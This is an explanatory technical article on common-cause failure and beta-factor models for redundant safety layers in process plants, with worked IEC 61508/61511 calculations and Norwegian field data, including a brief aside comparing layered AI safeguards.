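# Independence, common-cause failure and diversity when crediting multiple safety layers

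## How safety layers earn credit and why independence matters

Plants that handle pressurised, flammable or toxic material usually rely on several safeguards to prevent an accident. Engineers estimate the probability that all of them fail by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one safeguard does not change the chance that another fails. Safeguards that share a design, location, supplier or maintenance crew may not be independent, and the real risk can then be many times the calculated one.

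Nuclear risk analysts have accounted for shared failures since the early 1970s, and the Norwegian offshore industry since the mid-1980s, according to *Common-Cause Failures*, a chapter of the textbook *Risk Assessment*. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) now set the main rules. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industry, which includes chemicals, oil refining, paper and non-nuclear power generation. Developers of AI systems also stack safeguards, such as trained refusals, classifiers that screen requests and monitors that check outputs. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of these safeguards is likewise assuming that they fail independently.

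### A vessel and its safeguards

*BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (British Standards Institution, 2003), the British printing of the guidance part of IEC 61511, gives a worked example of a vessel that holds a volatile, flammable liquid. A basic process control system (BPCS), which runs the plant in normal operation, reads the liquid level and adjusts a valve. The pressure can rise too far if the BPCS fails or an external fire heats the vessel. Each such rise is a demand, an event that requires a safeguard to act. The assumed frequency is one demand in ten years, or 0.1 per year.

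Two safeguards are already in place to prevent a demand from causing a release. A separate pressure transmitter sounds an alarm, and an operator who hears it should stop the inflow. If the pressure keeps rising, a mechanical relief layer vents the contents to a flare. A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails to act when a demand occurs, and its risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD. In this example, the alarm, the operator and the relief layer each have an illustrative PFD of 0.1, not taken from field data, which gives each a risk reduction factor of 10.

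The alarm achieves nothing unless the operator responds, so the pair succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and fails with probability 0.19. A release also requires the relief layer to fail:

0.1 per year × 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.0019 per year

That is one release in about 530 years, against a target of less than one in 10,000 years. A second mechanical layer with a PFD of 0.1 would reduce the frequency to 0.00019 per year, still nearly twice the target. The example therefore replaces that second layer with a safety instrumented system (SIS), which uses sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as valves to bring the plant to a safe state. This SIS closes an extra shutdown valve when the pressure is too high. With a PFD of 0.01 for this function, the calculated frequency falls to 0.000019 per year, about a fifth of the target.

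The 0.01 figure comes from a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of required risk reduction. The bands for functions that act on demand are as follows.

| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

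The vessel's SIS function must meet SIL 2, and the calculation uses the lowest risk reduction in that band. A safeguard's credit is the risk reduction that such a calculation may attribute to it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1 (2003)* (2009), an identical adoption of the standard's first edition, defines a protection layer as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". A relief valve that fails whenever the alarm fails is therefore not a separate layer in the strict sense, however well built it is. The same text lets designers meet a SIL 3 requirement by combining a SIL 2 system with a SIL 1 system. Multiplying their failure probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the threshold of SIL 3, but this calculation is valid only if the two systems fail independently.

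### What the multiplication assumes

If three layers each have a PFD of 0.1 and fail independently, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands, a risk reduction factor of 1,000. If they always fail together, all three fail on 0.1 of demands, and the factor is 10, the same as for one layer. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each has a PFD of 0.1 in both cases.

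The rule that covers both cases, and everything between them, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where A and B are the failures of two layers on the same demand. Independence is the special case in which P(B given A) equals P(B). For a third layer the expression gains a further factor, the probability that C fails given that A and B have both failed. The quantity that matters for each added layer is therefore its PFD on those demands that have already defeated the layers before it. Its average PFD over all demands can be a poor guide to that.

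A correlation coefficient, phi, expresses the dependence between two layers as one number. Score each layer 1 on a demand where it fails and 0 where it works. For layers with PFDs p1 and p2, the variances of these scores are p1(1−p1) and p2(1−p2), and their covariance is P(A and B) − p1·p2. Phi is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Rearranged, this gives an exact identity:

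P(A and B) = p1·p2 + phi·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

With p1 = p2 = 0.1 and phi = 0.2, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. Both layers therefore fail on 2.8% of demands, and the combined risk reduction factor is about 36, compared with 100 if the layers were independent. When one layer has failed, the other fails 28% of the time, rather than the 10% expected under independence.

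The same phi increases the probability of joint failure by a much larger factor when the layers are more reliable. If both PFDs are 0.01, independent layers would fail together on 0.0001 of demands, while layers with a phi of 0.2 would do so on about 0.0021, some twenty times as many. This happens because the part of the joint probability due to correlation shrinks roughly in proportion to the PFD of each layer, while the product of the two PFDs shrinks with its square.

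Phi also needs careful interpretation when the layers have unequal PFDs. Two layers can never fail together more often than the better one fails, so for PFDs of 0.1 and 0.01 the highest possible phi is about 0.30. At that value the weaker layer fails whenever the better one does, so it is useless as a backup, even though 0.30 may look like a mild correlation. With three or more layers, the pairwise phi values do not determine the probability that all the layers fail together.

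Dependence between layers can in principle reduce risk. *Common-Cause Failures* distinguishes positive dependence, where one failure makes another more likely, from negative dependence, where phi is below zero and the product P(A) × P(B) overstates the risk of both failing. The Bureau of Indian Standards text includes only the harmful case, P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), in its definition of dependent failure.

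The vessel calculation leaves all of this out. The British Standards Institution text states that the event tree ignores any failure shared by the alarm and the SIS function, and any failure that both might share with the BPCS level sensor. It calls the resulting increase in risk substantial but gives no figure. In the worst case, the SIS function would fail only on demands that also defeated the alarm and the relief layer, and the release frequency would be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year. That is about fifty times the calculated result and ten times the target, with every individual PFD unchanged.

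Such overlaps occur in real plants. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. Brazier (2025), in *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control*, describes how a faulty level switch kept both an alarm and the automatic pipeline shutdown from working. An analyst who credited the alarm and the shutdown separately would have counted the same switch twice.

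### Redundancy inside a layer, independence between layers

The SIS function in the vessel example can use two pressure sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown. Each sensor is a channel, one of several redundant sets of equipment that can perform the same function. In M-out-of-N (MooN) voting, M of the N channels must work for the function to succeed. The two sensors form a one-out-of-two (1oo2) arrangement, which fails to trip only if both sensors fail. Two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting also trips when one channel fails to respond, and a false signal from one channel cannot shut down the plant.

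The same laws of probability apply to a pair of sensors and a pair of protection layers, but the standards treat them differently. Channels within a layer are usually alike, so IEC 61508 assumes some shared failure and quantifies it with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 also require each subsystem to tolerate a minimum number of hardware faults. Neither standard gives an equivalent default number for failures shared between layers. IEC 61511 has separate clauses on whether layers are independent enough to be credited together.

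The Bureau of Indian Standards text follows this division, using "common cause failure" for the channels of one system and "dependent failure" as a broader term that also covers protection layers. Engineers often use common-cause failure for both, and this wider sense is more useful when the boundary between a channel and a layer is unclear. Confusing the two levels leads to the error of counting a third sensor in the SIS as another layer. The sensor improves the PFD of the existing layer but does not add a new one, because all three sensors still depend on the same logic solver and shutdown valve.

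### Random and systematic failure

Random hardware failures happen as parts wear, corrode or drift. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a large population of valves sticks at a fairly steady rate, from which engineers can compute a PFD. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in a specification, design, software or procedure. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and repair without modification usually leaves the cause in place.

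Suppose an engineer specifies a trip point of 12 bar for a vessel that needs one of 10 bar. Both pressure sensors then work perfectly but act too late on every demand. A second identical sensor protects well against a random fault in the first, but not against this specification error. According to the British Standards Institution text, redundant channels of identical hardware are of little use against systematic failures.

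The parts of IEC 61511 differ in tone on whether systematic failures can be given a probability. The notes to the definitions in Part 1 rule out statistical quantification, on the grounds that the events that lead to these failures are hard to predict. Part 3 allows an estimate for some of them but treats the result as uncertain. In both parts, a SIL is a claim about systematic as well as random failures, and designers support the claim about systematic failures mainly by following prescribed methods of specification, development and checking. A PFD computed from component failure rates therefore covers only some of the possible failures.

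Failure can still be probabilistic because the demands vary. Faulty software may respond correctly to one pressure transient and wrongly to another, every time, so its PFD depends on how often the transients it mishandles arise. Whether two such safeguards fail independently depends on whether the demands that defeat one also tend to defeat the other.

### Root causes and coupling factors

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more channels or layers fail, together or within a short time. Failures at slightly different times count because a failed safeguard can go unnoticed until the next test. Two sensors that fail from corrosion a month apart are both useless if a demand arrives before anyone inspects them.

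Analysts split such a failure into a root cause, which is the reason a component fails, and a coupling factor, which is the shared property that lets the cause reach several components. If a technician calibrates the alarm transmitter and both SIS sensors against a faulty reference gauge, the gauge is the root cause, and the common technician, tool and procedure are the coupling factor. Repairing the gauge removes the root cause, but assigning the alarm and the SIS to different crews with different gauges removes the coupling and so also protects against gauge faults that nobody has found yet. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 appears to adopt the same split, since the catalogue entry for its part on definitions lists "common cause initiators" and "common cause coupling" among the new terms (IEC, 2026).

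### Which editions are in force

IEC 61508 is currently in its second edition, which replaced the first edition of 1998 (IEC, 2010). Part 1 of the third edition is still in development, and voting on it is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the third edition's expected publication date.

According to IEC (2026), the planned changes add requirements on common-cause failure in an annex to Part 2 and new methods for estimating the beta factor in Part 6. They also clarify the scope of Part 1 on artificial intelligence, which the draft treats as a class of software technology. The draft series sets no binding requirements on deliberate attack outside the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to separate security standards.

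The second edition of IEC 61511, the process industry standard, dates from 2016, and the United States adopted it as a national standard in late 2017 (Control Global, *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*). The vessel example comes from the first edition of Part 3, IEC (2003), which IEC withdrew in 2016. According to IEC's contents list, the second edition of Part 3 keeps an event-tree method with an example in the same annex.

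Catalogues also list an "IEC 61511:2026", which is a bundle of existing, unchanged documents rather than a new edition. It contains Part 1 of 2016 with its 2017 amendment, Parts 2 and 3 of 2016, and two technical reports from 2018 and 2020 (IEC, 2026).

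## The beta-factor model of common-cause failure

One cause can disable both pressure sensors in a SIS, so squaring the PFD of one sensor understates the PFD of the pair. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, corrects for this with one extra number. *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach across the nuclear, railway and process industries, and identifies 20 distinct versions of it in a literature review.

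### One failure rate in two parts

The model is mainly used for dangerous undetected failures, the faults that would stop a channel from acting on a demand and that no self-test reveals. A sensor frozen at a normal reading is one example. Such a fault stays hidden until a crew carries out a proof test, a periodic check for faults of this kind. If λ is the hourly rate at which one channel suffers these failures, the model splits it in two:

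λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The beta-factor model divides a channel's failure rate into failures confined to that channel and failures from causes that disable every redundant channel. β is the fraction in the second group. With a β of 10%, one in ten hidden failures of a sensor has a cause that also disables its partner. Engineers estimate β from checklists, expert judgement or field records.

Some shared causes are specific enough to model separately. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors connected to the process through one tap, which solids can plug. An analyst with data on plugged taps can enter that event directly in the fault tree and leave β to cover the remaining shared causes. Counting plugged taps in both places would overstate the risk.

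### The PFD of two channels

Suppose a crew tests both channels every τ hours, finds every fault and repairs it at once. If the failure rate λ is constant and λτ is small, the probability that a channel has failed by t hours after a test is close to λt. A demand can arrive at any time, so the channel's PFD is the average of λt over the test interval, which is λτ/2.

A 1oo2 pair fails on demand only if both channels are down. Independent failures produce that state with probability ((1 − β)λt)² at time t, and the average over the interval is ((1 − β)λτ)²/3. The common part acts like a single component that disables the pair when it fails. Its rate is βλ, so it contributes βλτ/2. Together:

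PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

IEC 61508-6, the part of the standard that gives calculation guidance, derives the same independent term differently. Lundteigen and Rausand set out the steps in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. With β ignored, the first failure occurs at a rate of 2λ, because either channel may fail first, and lasts τ/2 on average. The other channel fails during that time at rate λ, so double failures occur at a rate of 2λ × τ/2 × λ = λ²τ. Each lasts τ/3 on average before the next test, which gives λ²τ × τ/3 = (λτ)²/3. Larger groups need one more step for each further failure.

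Multiplying the two average PFDs would give (λτ/2)² = (λτ)²/4, which is too low. Both channels are least likely to have failed just after a test and most likely just before the next one. Testing them together therefore creates a slight dependence even when they share no cause of failure.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Both channels have the same constant failure rate.
- The crew tests them at the same time, and the tests find every fault.
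- Repair time is negligible.
- Every common cause disables both channels at the same moment.

The last assumption suits a sudden shock such as a power surge. Heat or vibration may instead disable the channels one after another. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the average downtime then depends on the voting arrangement and how the channels degrade.

Failures that self-tests detect have their own factor, βD, but they usually add little because repair takes hours rather than months. Imperfect proof tests matter more. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a shutdown function with three pressure transmitters, a logic solver and two valves. The function's risk reduction factor falls from 717 to 295 if the yearly tests find only 85% of hidden faults in the valves, 90% in the transmitters and 98% in the logic solver.

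### A worked example

Take λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, so that τ = 8,760 hours and λτ = 0.00876.

| Arrangement | Independent term | Common term | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | – | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 228 |
| 1oo2, β = 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 39,000 |
| 1oo2, β = 2% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | about 8,900 |
| 1oo2, β = 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2,180 |

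If the two layers are assumed to be independent, the pair falls in the PFD band for SIL 4. A β of only 2% moves it to SIL 3 and removes more than three-quarters of the credit calculated under that assumption. A β of 10% leaves about one-eighteenth of it.

The common term dominates because it is proportional to a small number, while the independent term contains the square of that number. With these values, the common term is larger once β exceeds about 0.6%, and at a β of 10% it makes up 95% of the total.

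One channel has a PFD of λτ/2, and the pair's PFD cannot fall below βλτ/2, so the second channel multiplies the credit by at most 1/β. With a β of 10%, this limit is 10 and the pair in the example achieves 9.5; with a β of 2%, the limit is 50 and the pair achieves 39.

For identical channels with small PFDs, the correlation coefficient phi is approximately equal to β whenever the common term dominates. In the example with a β of 10%, phi is 0.10. If one channel has failed when a demand occurs, the other has also failed about 10.5% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a channel taken at random.

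### Why the plain model gives a third channel so little credit

Suppose the designer adds a third sensor and lets any one of the three trigger the shutdown. If the sensors were independent, the PFD would be (λτ)³/4 and the risk reduction factor almost six million. The beta-factor model gives:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)³/4 + βλτ/2

With a β of 10%, the third sensor raises the factor from about 2,180 to 2,280, a gain of less than 5%, because it almost eliminates the independent term but leaves the common term unchanged. Testing the original pair twice a year instead would roughly double the factor, to about 4,460, because it halves the common term.

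The common term is also the same for 2oo3 voting, where the independent term becomes ((1 − β)λτ)² and the factor is about 2,000. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain, the plain model assumes that a common-cause event always disables every channel, but many such events disable only some of them. A technician might miscalibrate two of three sensors before noticing the mistake. A 1oo3 arrangement would still work after that error, so the plain model can give it too little credit. A 2oo3 arrangement would fail, so the model gives it too much credit if the estimate of β covers only events that disable all three sensors.

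### Correction factors for voting

PDS, a method widely used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, adjusts the common-cause term βλτ/2 for the voting arrangement by multiplying it by a configuration factor, written C with the arrangement as a subscript. PDS is a Norwegian acronym for the reliability of computer-based safety systems. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) present the method's treatment of common-cause failure as a remedy for a weakness in the IEC standards.

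Rausand and Lundteigen derive the factors from conditional probabilities. Let Q be the PFD of one channel, here λτ/2. Beta now has a narrower meaning, the probability that a second channel has failed given that a first one has. A new parameter, β₂, is the probability that a third has failed given that two have. All three channels then fail with probability β₂βQ. A particular pair fails while the third channel survives with probability (1 − β₂)βQ, and there are three such pairs. The common terms are therefore:

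1oo3: β₂βQ

2oo3: 3(1 − β₂)βQ + β₂βQ = (3 − 2β₂)βQ

The 2013 version of PDS sets β₂ at 0.5, based on expert judgement, which gives factors of 0.5 for 1oo3 and 2.0 for 2oo3. Setting β₂ to 1 would make both factors 1 and give the plain beta-factor model.

| Channels that must work | 2 installed | 3 installed | 4 installed | 5 installed | 6 installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
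| 2 | – | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | – | – | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 4.5 |

On these values a third channel is worth having. With a β of 10%, the 1oo3 arrangement has a risk reduction factor of about 4,560, twice that of two channels. Returns still diminish quickly, because going from two channels to six, any one of which is enough, reduces the common-cause term by a factor of less than seven.

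The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-6 gives its own multipliers in Table D.5. They apply to a base β for the 1oo2 arrangement, and the 2oo3 multiplier is 1.5. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, by SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that publishes the PDS handbooks, noted that a committee draft of IEC 61508 had suggested correction factors similar to those in PDS. The two sets are not identical. For the 2oo3 sensors in the example, the risk reduction factor is about 2,000 in the plain model, 1,400 with the IEC multiplier and 1,050 with the PDS factor.

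The choice matters less when another part of the safety function contributes most of the PFD. In the Association's example, the multiplier raises β for the three transmitters from 10% to 15% and their combined PFD from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The risk reduction factor of the whole function falls only from 777 to 717, because the two shutdown valves account for most of its PFD. Those valves form a 1oo2 pair, to which no multiplier applies, and nearly nine-tenths of their PFD comes from the common-cause term.

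### Models that describe partial failures

Other models directly estimate how many channels a shared cause disables. They describe partial failures better than a single β can, but they need more data.

The alpha-factor model uses the fractions of failure events that involve exactly one channel, exactly two, and so on, estimated from counts of past events. Few plants see enough common-cause failures to estimate these fractions, so analysts pool records from many plants. The nuclear industry has done this since 1994 through the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange.

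Alpha and beta factors are easy to confuse, but an alpha factor is a fraction of failure events, while beta is a fraction of component failures. Suppose the records for many two-channel systems contain 90 single failures and 10 double failures. The alpha factor for double failures is 10 out of 100 events, or 10%. Those events include 110 component failures, of which 20 came from double failures, so β is about 18%. Using the alpha factor as β would understate the common-cause term by almost half.

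The multiple Greek letter model keeps β as the probability that a failure is shared with at least one other channel. It adds γ for the probability that such a shared failure reaches a further channel, δ for the one after that, and so on. Each letter needs its own estimate, based on fewer events than the one before. Nero (2025) observes in *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis* that field data are rarely available for individual channel designs.

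In the binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, shocks arrive at random at a rate ν, and each shock disables each channel independently with probability p. Rausand and Lundteigen work through an example with one shock per 100,000 hours, a p of 0.2, yearly tests and an independent failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A 1oo3 system fails if a shock disables all three channels, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, and its PFD is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. A 2oo3 system also fails if a shock disables exactly two channels, which raises the probability to 0.104 and the PFD to 6.5 × 10⁻³, about 17 times as high.

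The shock rate is hard to estimate because it requires a record of every shock, including those that disabled nothing. In this example, about 51% of shocks (0.8³) would leave all three channels working, and these would probably not appear in a maintenance log. The assumption that channels respond independently to a shock is also optimistic when they share a weakness, such as a seal that always leaks above a certain temperature.

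### Unlike channels

The basic model assumes identical channels, but designers may install different ones to guard against shared failures. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a common workaround, which replaces the separate failure rates with their geometric mean. For two channels, the common-cause rate becomes β√(λ₁λ₂). They consider the method adequate when the rates are of the same order of magnitude and warn that it may otherwise give unrealistic results.

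Applying β to the geometric mean of two channels' failure rates can give an impossible result. If the rates are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ per hour, the geometric mean is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, and a β of 10% gives a common-cause rate of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. This is more than three times the total failure rate of the better channel, which is impossible because every common-cause failure is also a failure of that channel. With a β of 10%, this happens whenever one rate is more than 100 times the other.

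The geometric mean also doesn't determine what β should be for channels of different types. Nero's preprint proposes a separate value for each channel, equal to the probability that the channel fails when a common-cause event occurs. The method adds the probabilities of every combination of channel failures that would defeat the system. For a mechanical switch, a digital transmitter and an analogue sensor with values of 4%, 8% and 5%, at least two fail in about 0.9% of common-cause events. Across three case studies, Nero reports results 4% to 28% lower than those from a uniform value.

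The combinations are simple to calculate only because Nero assumes that each channel fails or survives independently once the event has occurred. That assumption has a large effect even for identical channels. In Nero's example with three channels at 5% each, two or more fail in 0.725% of events, whereas the IEC multiplier for 2oo3 voting raises a β of 5% to 7.5%. The first figure is a probability per common-cause event, while the second is a fraction of a channel's failures. An engineer who used the first in place of the second would understate the common term about tenfold.

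### Software

Annex D of IEC 61508-6 gives a method for estimating β that covers only "hardware-related common cause failures" (IEC, 2010). A β of 2% for two logic solvers therefore leaves out a programming error present in both. The draft third edition of Part 6 (IEC, 2025) adds methods for circuit boards and complex semiconductors, but the annex is still restricted to hardware. The draft's introduction states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified.

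Nuclear researchers have nevertheless tried to assign a beta factor to software. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) studied a digital reactor trip system with four divisions. Each division has two processors that compare sensor readings with trip limits, and all eight run the same program. They used a version of the beta-factor model in which a processor can belong to several groups. One group contained all eight processors, and each of the other four contained one division's two processors, which read the same sensors.

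Shorthill and colleagues had little operating data on software failures, so they scored each group on eight attributes, including the diversity of the software and the similarity of its inputs. They adapted a checklist designed for hardware and raised its maximum β from 0.3 to 0.999. For the group of all eight processors, β was 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software; for each division's pair, it was 0.123 and 0.568. The two software values add up to 0.997, so only 0.3% of a processor's software failures would affect that processor alone.

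The software values are much higher than the hardware values, as expected for identical programs, but they are not measurements. The researchers chose the weights and limits expecting shared failures to dominate, and they report that the results match this assumption. The method also applies only to identical components, so it cannot estimate the benefit of writing a second, different program.

The same study also gives a result that is harder to accept. A second set of processors votes on the trip signals, and in the case study these all run the same software on the same inputs. They form a single group with a software β of 0.568, so 43% of their software failures are confined to one processor. The processors with the most similar inputs thus appear far more independent than those that read different sensors. This happens because the method sums the beta factors of the two groups that the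 first set belongs to, while the voting processors belong to only one group.

The PFD formula also fits software poorly because it assumes that hidden failures accumulate between proof tests, whereas a programming error is present from installation. A test that does not reproduce the conditions that trigger the error will not find it or reset the probability of failure.

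## How beta values are estimated, and what field data show

The credit for a redundant pair of channels depends mainly on β, but few plants record enough shared failures to measure it, so designers usually take a value from a handbook or calculate one with a checklist, such as the one in Annex D of IEC 61508-6. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) tested handbook values against maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They suggest values more than twice the earlier ones for every type of equipment.

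### The Annex D checklist

Annex D contains 37 questions about defences against common-cause failure. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) lists the eight groups of questions.

| Group | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Separation | Do the signal cables of the channels run separately everywhere? |
| Diversity | Do the sensors use different physical principles? |
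| Complexity and maturity | Have the design techniques worked in the field for over five years? |
| Analysis and feedback | Do designers receive a full analysis of field failures? |
| Procedures | Do crews maintain the channels at different times? |
| Training and safety culture | Do designers and maintainers understand common-cause failures? |
| Environmental control | Will temperature, dust and vibration stay within the tested range? |
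| Environmental testing | Has the system passed recognised tests for those influences? |

Each question carries two scores, X and Y, and the engineer adds up both for every "yes". X reflects defences that work better alongside automatic self-tests, and Y reflects those that do not. The distinction matters because a shared cause may disable two channels some time apart. A frequent self-test can then reveal the first failure before the second occurs. The engineer therefore calculates two totals:

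S = X + Y, for failures that self-tests miss

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y, for failures that self-tests detect

Z runs from 0 to 2 and rises as the self-tests find more faults and run more often. A table converts each total into a β for a pair of channels.

| Total score | β for logic solvers | β for sensors and final elements |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
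| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

Suppose the answers for two pressure transmitters give an X of 30 and a Y of 35. S is 65, so β is 5%. With a Z of 1.5, S_D is 30 × 2.5 + 35 = 110, and the β for detected failures is 2%. If the designer reroutes the signal cables and gains three points, S rises to 68 and β stays at 5%. Two more points would lower β to 2% and roughly double the credit for the sensor pair in the earlier worked example.

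Hauge and colleagues criticise this insensitivity. Several answers must usually change before β changes, so a designer who separates two components better may get no credit for it. Hauge and colleagues also find some questions too general to answer during design.

### Where the scores come from

Annex D derives from two older methods. In 1987, R. A. Humphreys proposed a method with eight factors, weighted by expert judgement, that gives β values from 0.01% to 30%. The unified partial method, which V. P. Brand published in 1996, uses similar factors and became the standard approach in the British nuclear industry. *Facilitating β-Factor Estimation for Common Cause Failures of Safety-Related System* (Govardhan Rao et al., 2024) reports that Annex D names these two sources but does not explain how the questions or scores were chosen, and attributes the scores to engineering judgement.

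The method is at least a decade older than the 2010 date both papers give. The first edition of Part 6 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2000) contains an Annex D with the same title. That edition labels the annex as informative, which means engineers may use another method.

### Counting shared failures at six installations

SINTEF researchers reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications, the records crews file when equipment needs attention. The notifications covered three to four years at each installation. For each review, they met the operator's automation, mechanical and process specialists for three to five days and classified the failures one by one. The β estimates use only hidden dangerous failures.

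Hauge and colleagues classed failures as common-cause if components in the same equipment group failed from the same root cause within a limited time. In practice, the failures had to appear in the same test or at the same moment in operation. The components did not have to serve the same safety function, so failures of two blowdown valves on neighbouring sections of a plant could count as common-cause.

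The team kept a separate list of potential common-cause failures. It included a valve that a technician had adjusted wrongly, because the same technician and procedure could have affected other valves. The team used these cases to study causes but did not include them in the estimates of β.

| Equipment | Hidden failures | Of these, common-cause | Common-cause events | Suggested β | 2013 handbook β |
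|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 4 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 6 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 5 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 8 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 9 | 15% | 6% |

The 2013 values came from the PDS data handbook and were based mainly on expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry. All seven new values also exceed 10%, the highest β that Annex D gives for a pair of field components. For the pair of sensors in the earlier worked example, raising β from 6% to 15% cuts the risk reduction factor from about 3,500 to about 1,480.

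The study did not estimate β for logic solvers, because the plants did not tag logic solver components separately and recorded few logic solver failures. It therefore does not test the 0.5% to 5% range in Annex D.

### From counts to a beta value

The beta estimate for level transmitters depends on the method used. The transmitters had 54 hidden failures, 13 of which occurred in three common-cause events involving nine, two and two transmitters. The simplest method divides 13 by 54, which gives a beta of 24%. Hauge and colleagues consider this too high for general use, because the transmitters that failed together may have served different functions.

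A second estimate counts every event as a double failure. This gives 2 × 3 / (41 + 2 × 3), or 13%, and may understate β because it ignores the other seven transmitters in the largest event.

The third estimates the probability that, when one transmitter has failed, another particular transmitter in its group has failed too. If each group has n components and Y of them fail in a given event, then:

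β = ΣY(Y − 1) / [(n − 1)ΣY]

The sums run over all failure events, including single failures, for which Y(Y − 1) is zero. The records did not show how the plants grouped their transmitters, so the researchers set n to nine, the size of the largest event. The result is (72 + 2 + 2) / (8 × 54), or 18%.

One event, in which nine transmitters used an unsuitable measuring principle, contributes 72 of the 76 in the numerator. The assumed group size matters as much, since the same records would give about 7% with groups of 20. The researchers relied mainly on the third estimate but adjusted it by judgement, and settled on 15% for all process transmitters. For fire dampers they suggested 20%, although the three estimates ranged from 36% to 52%.

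The evidence that the old values were too low is stronger than the evidence for any particular new value. In every equipment group, even the lowest of the three estimates is at least twice the handbook figure.

Some choices about which failures to count push the results up, and others push them down. At some plants, operators tested pressure safety valves by listening for them to open, and recorded a failure if noise prevented them from hearing it. But the researchers excluded 34 failures of an obsolete flame detector at one installation. Counting these as a common-cause event would have raised the common-cause share of flame-detector failures from 35% to 74%.

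### What the components shared

Design errors caused the largest events among the shutdown valves. Nineteen valves closed too slowly because of poorly designed hydraulic connections. Another 11 failed to close because the plant had installed a type that opens, rather than closes, when it loses power or pressure. Ten valves on pipeline risers worked in normal operation but would not close at low pressure, when they were needed.

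Maintenance and the environment also contributed. Technicians set the measuring range of three pressure transmitters the wrong way round, and temperature changes thickened or thinned the hydraulic oil that drove six shutdown valves. Depending on the equipment, Hauge and colleagues attribute 25% to 50% of common-cause failures to design, 15% to 35% to the environment, and 25% to 40% to operation, maintenance and modification. These shares are subjective weightings based on records that are sometimes sparse. The notifications for seven of the 11 events involving pressure safety valves, for example, included no cause.

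Many of these faults are systematic and, like programming errors, fit the beta-factor formula only roughly. For example, if a valve is the wrong type, replacing it with the right one removes the fault permanently.

Repairs often left the cause in place. Crews sometimes ran a slow valve repeatedly until it closed in time, then returned it to service. At one installation, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test, and all six failed again two years later. The plants had not identified many of the multiple failures as common-cause, even when the same fault appeared in successive tests.

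### Differences between installations

For shutdown valves, the group with the most data, β ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. At one installation, every hidden fire damper failure was part of a common-cause event, while other installations had no such events in some equipment groups. The same event rarely occurred at more than one plant.

An average β can therefore be badly wrong for a particular plant. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions for redundant systems may be too optimistic, and they recommend adjusting the average to local conditions.

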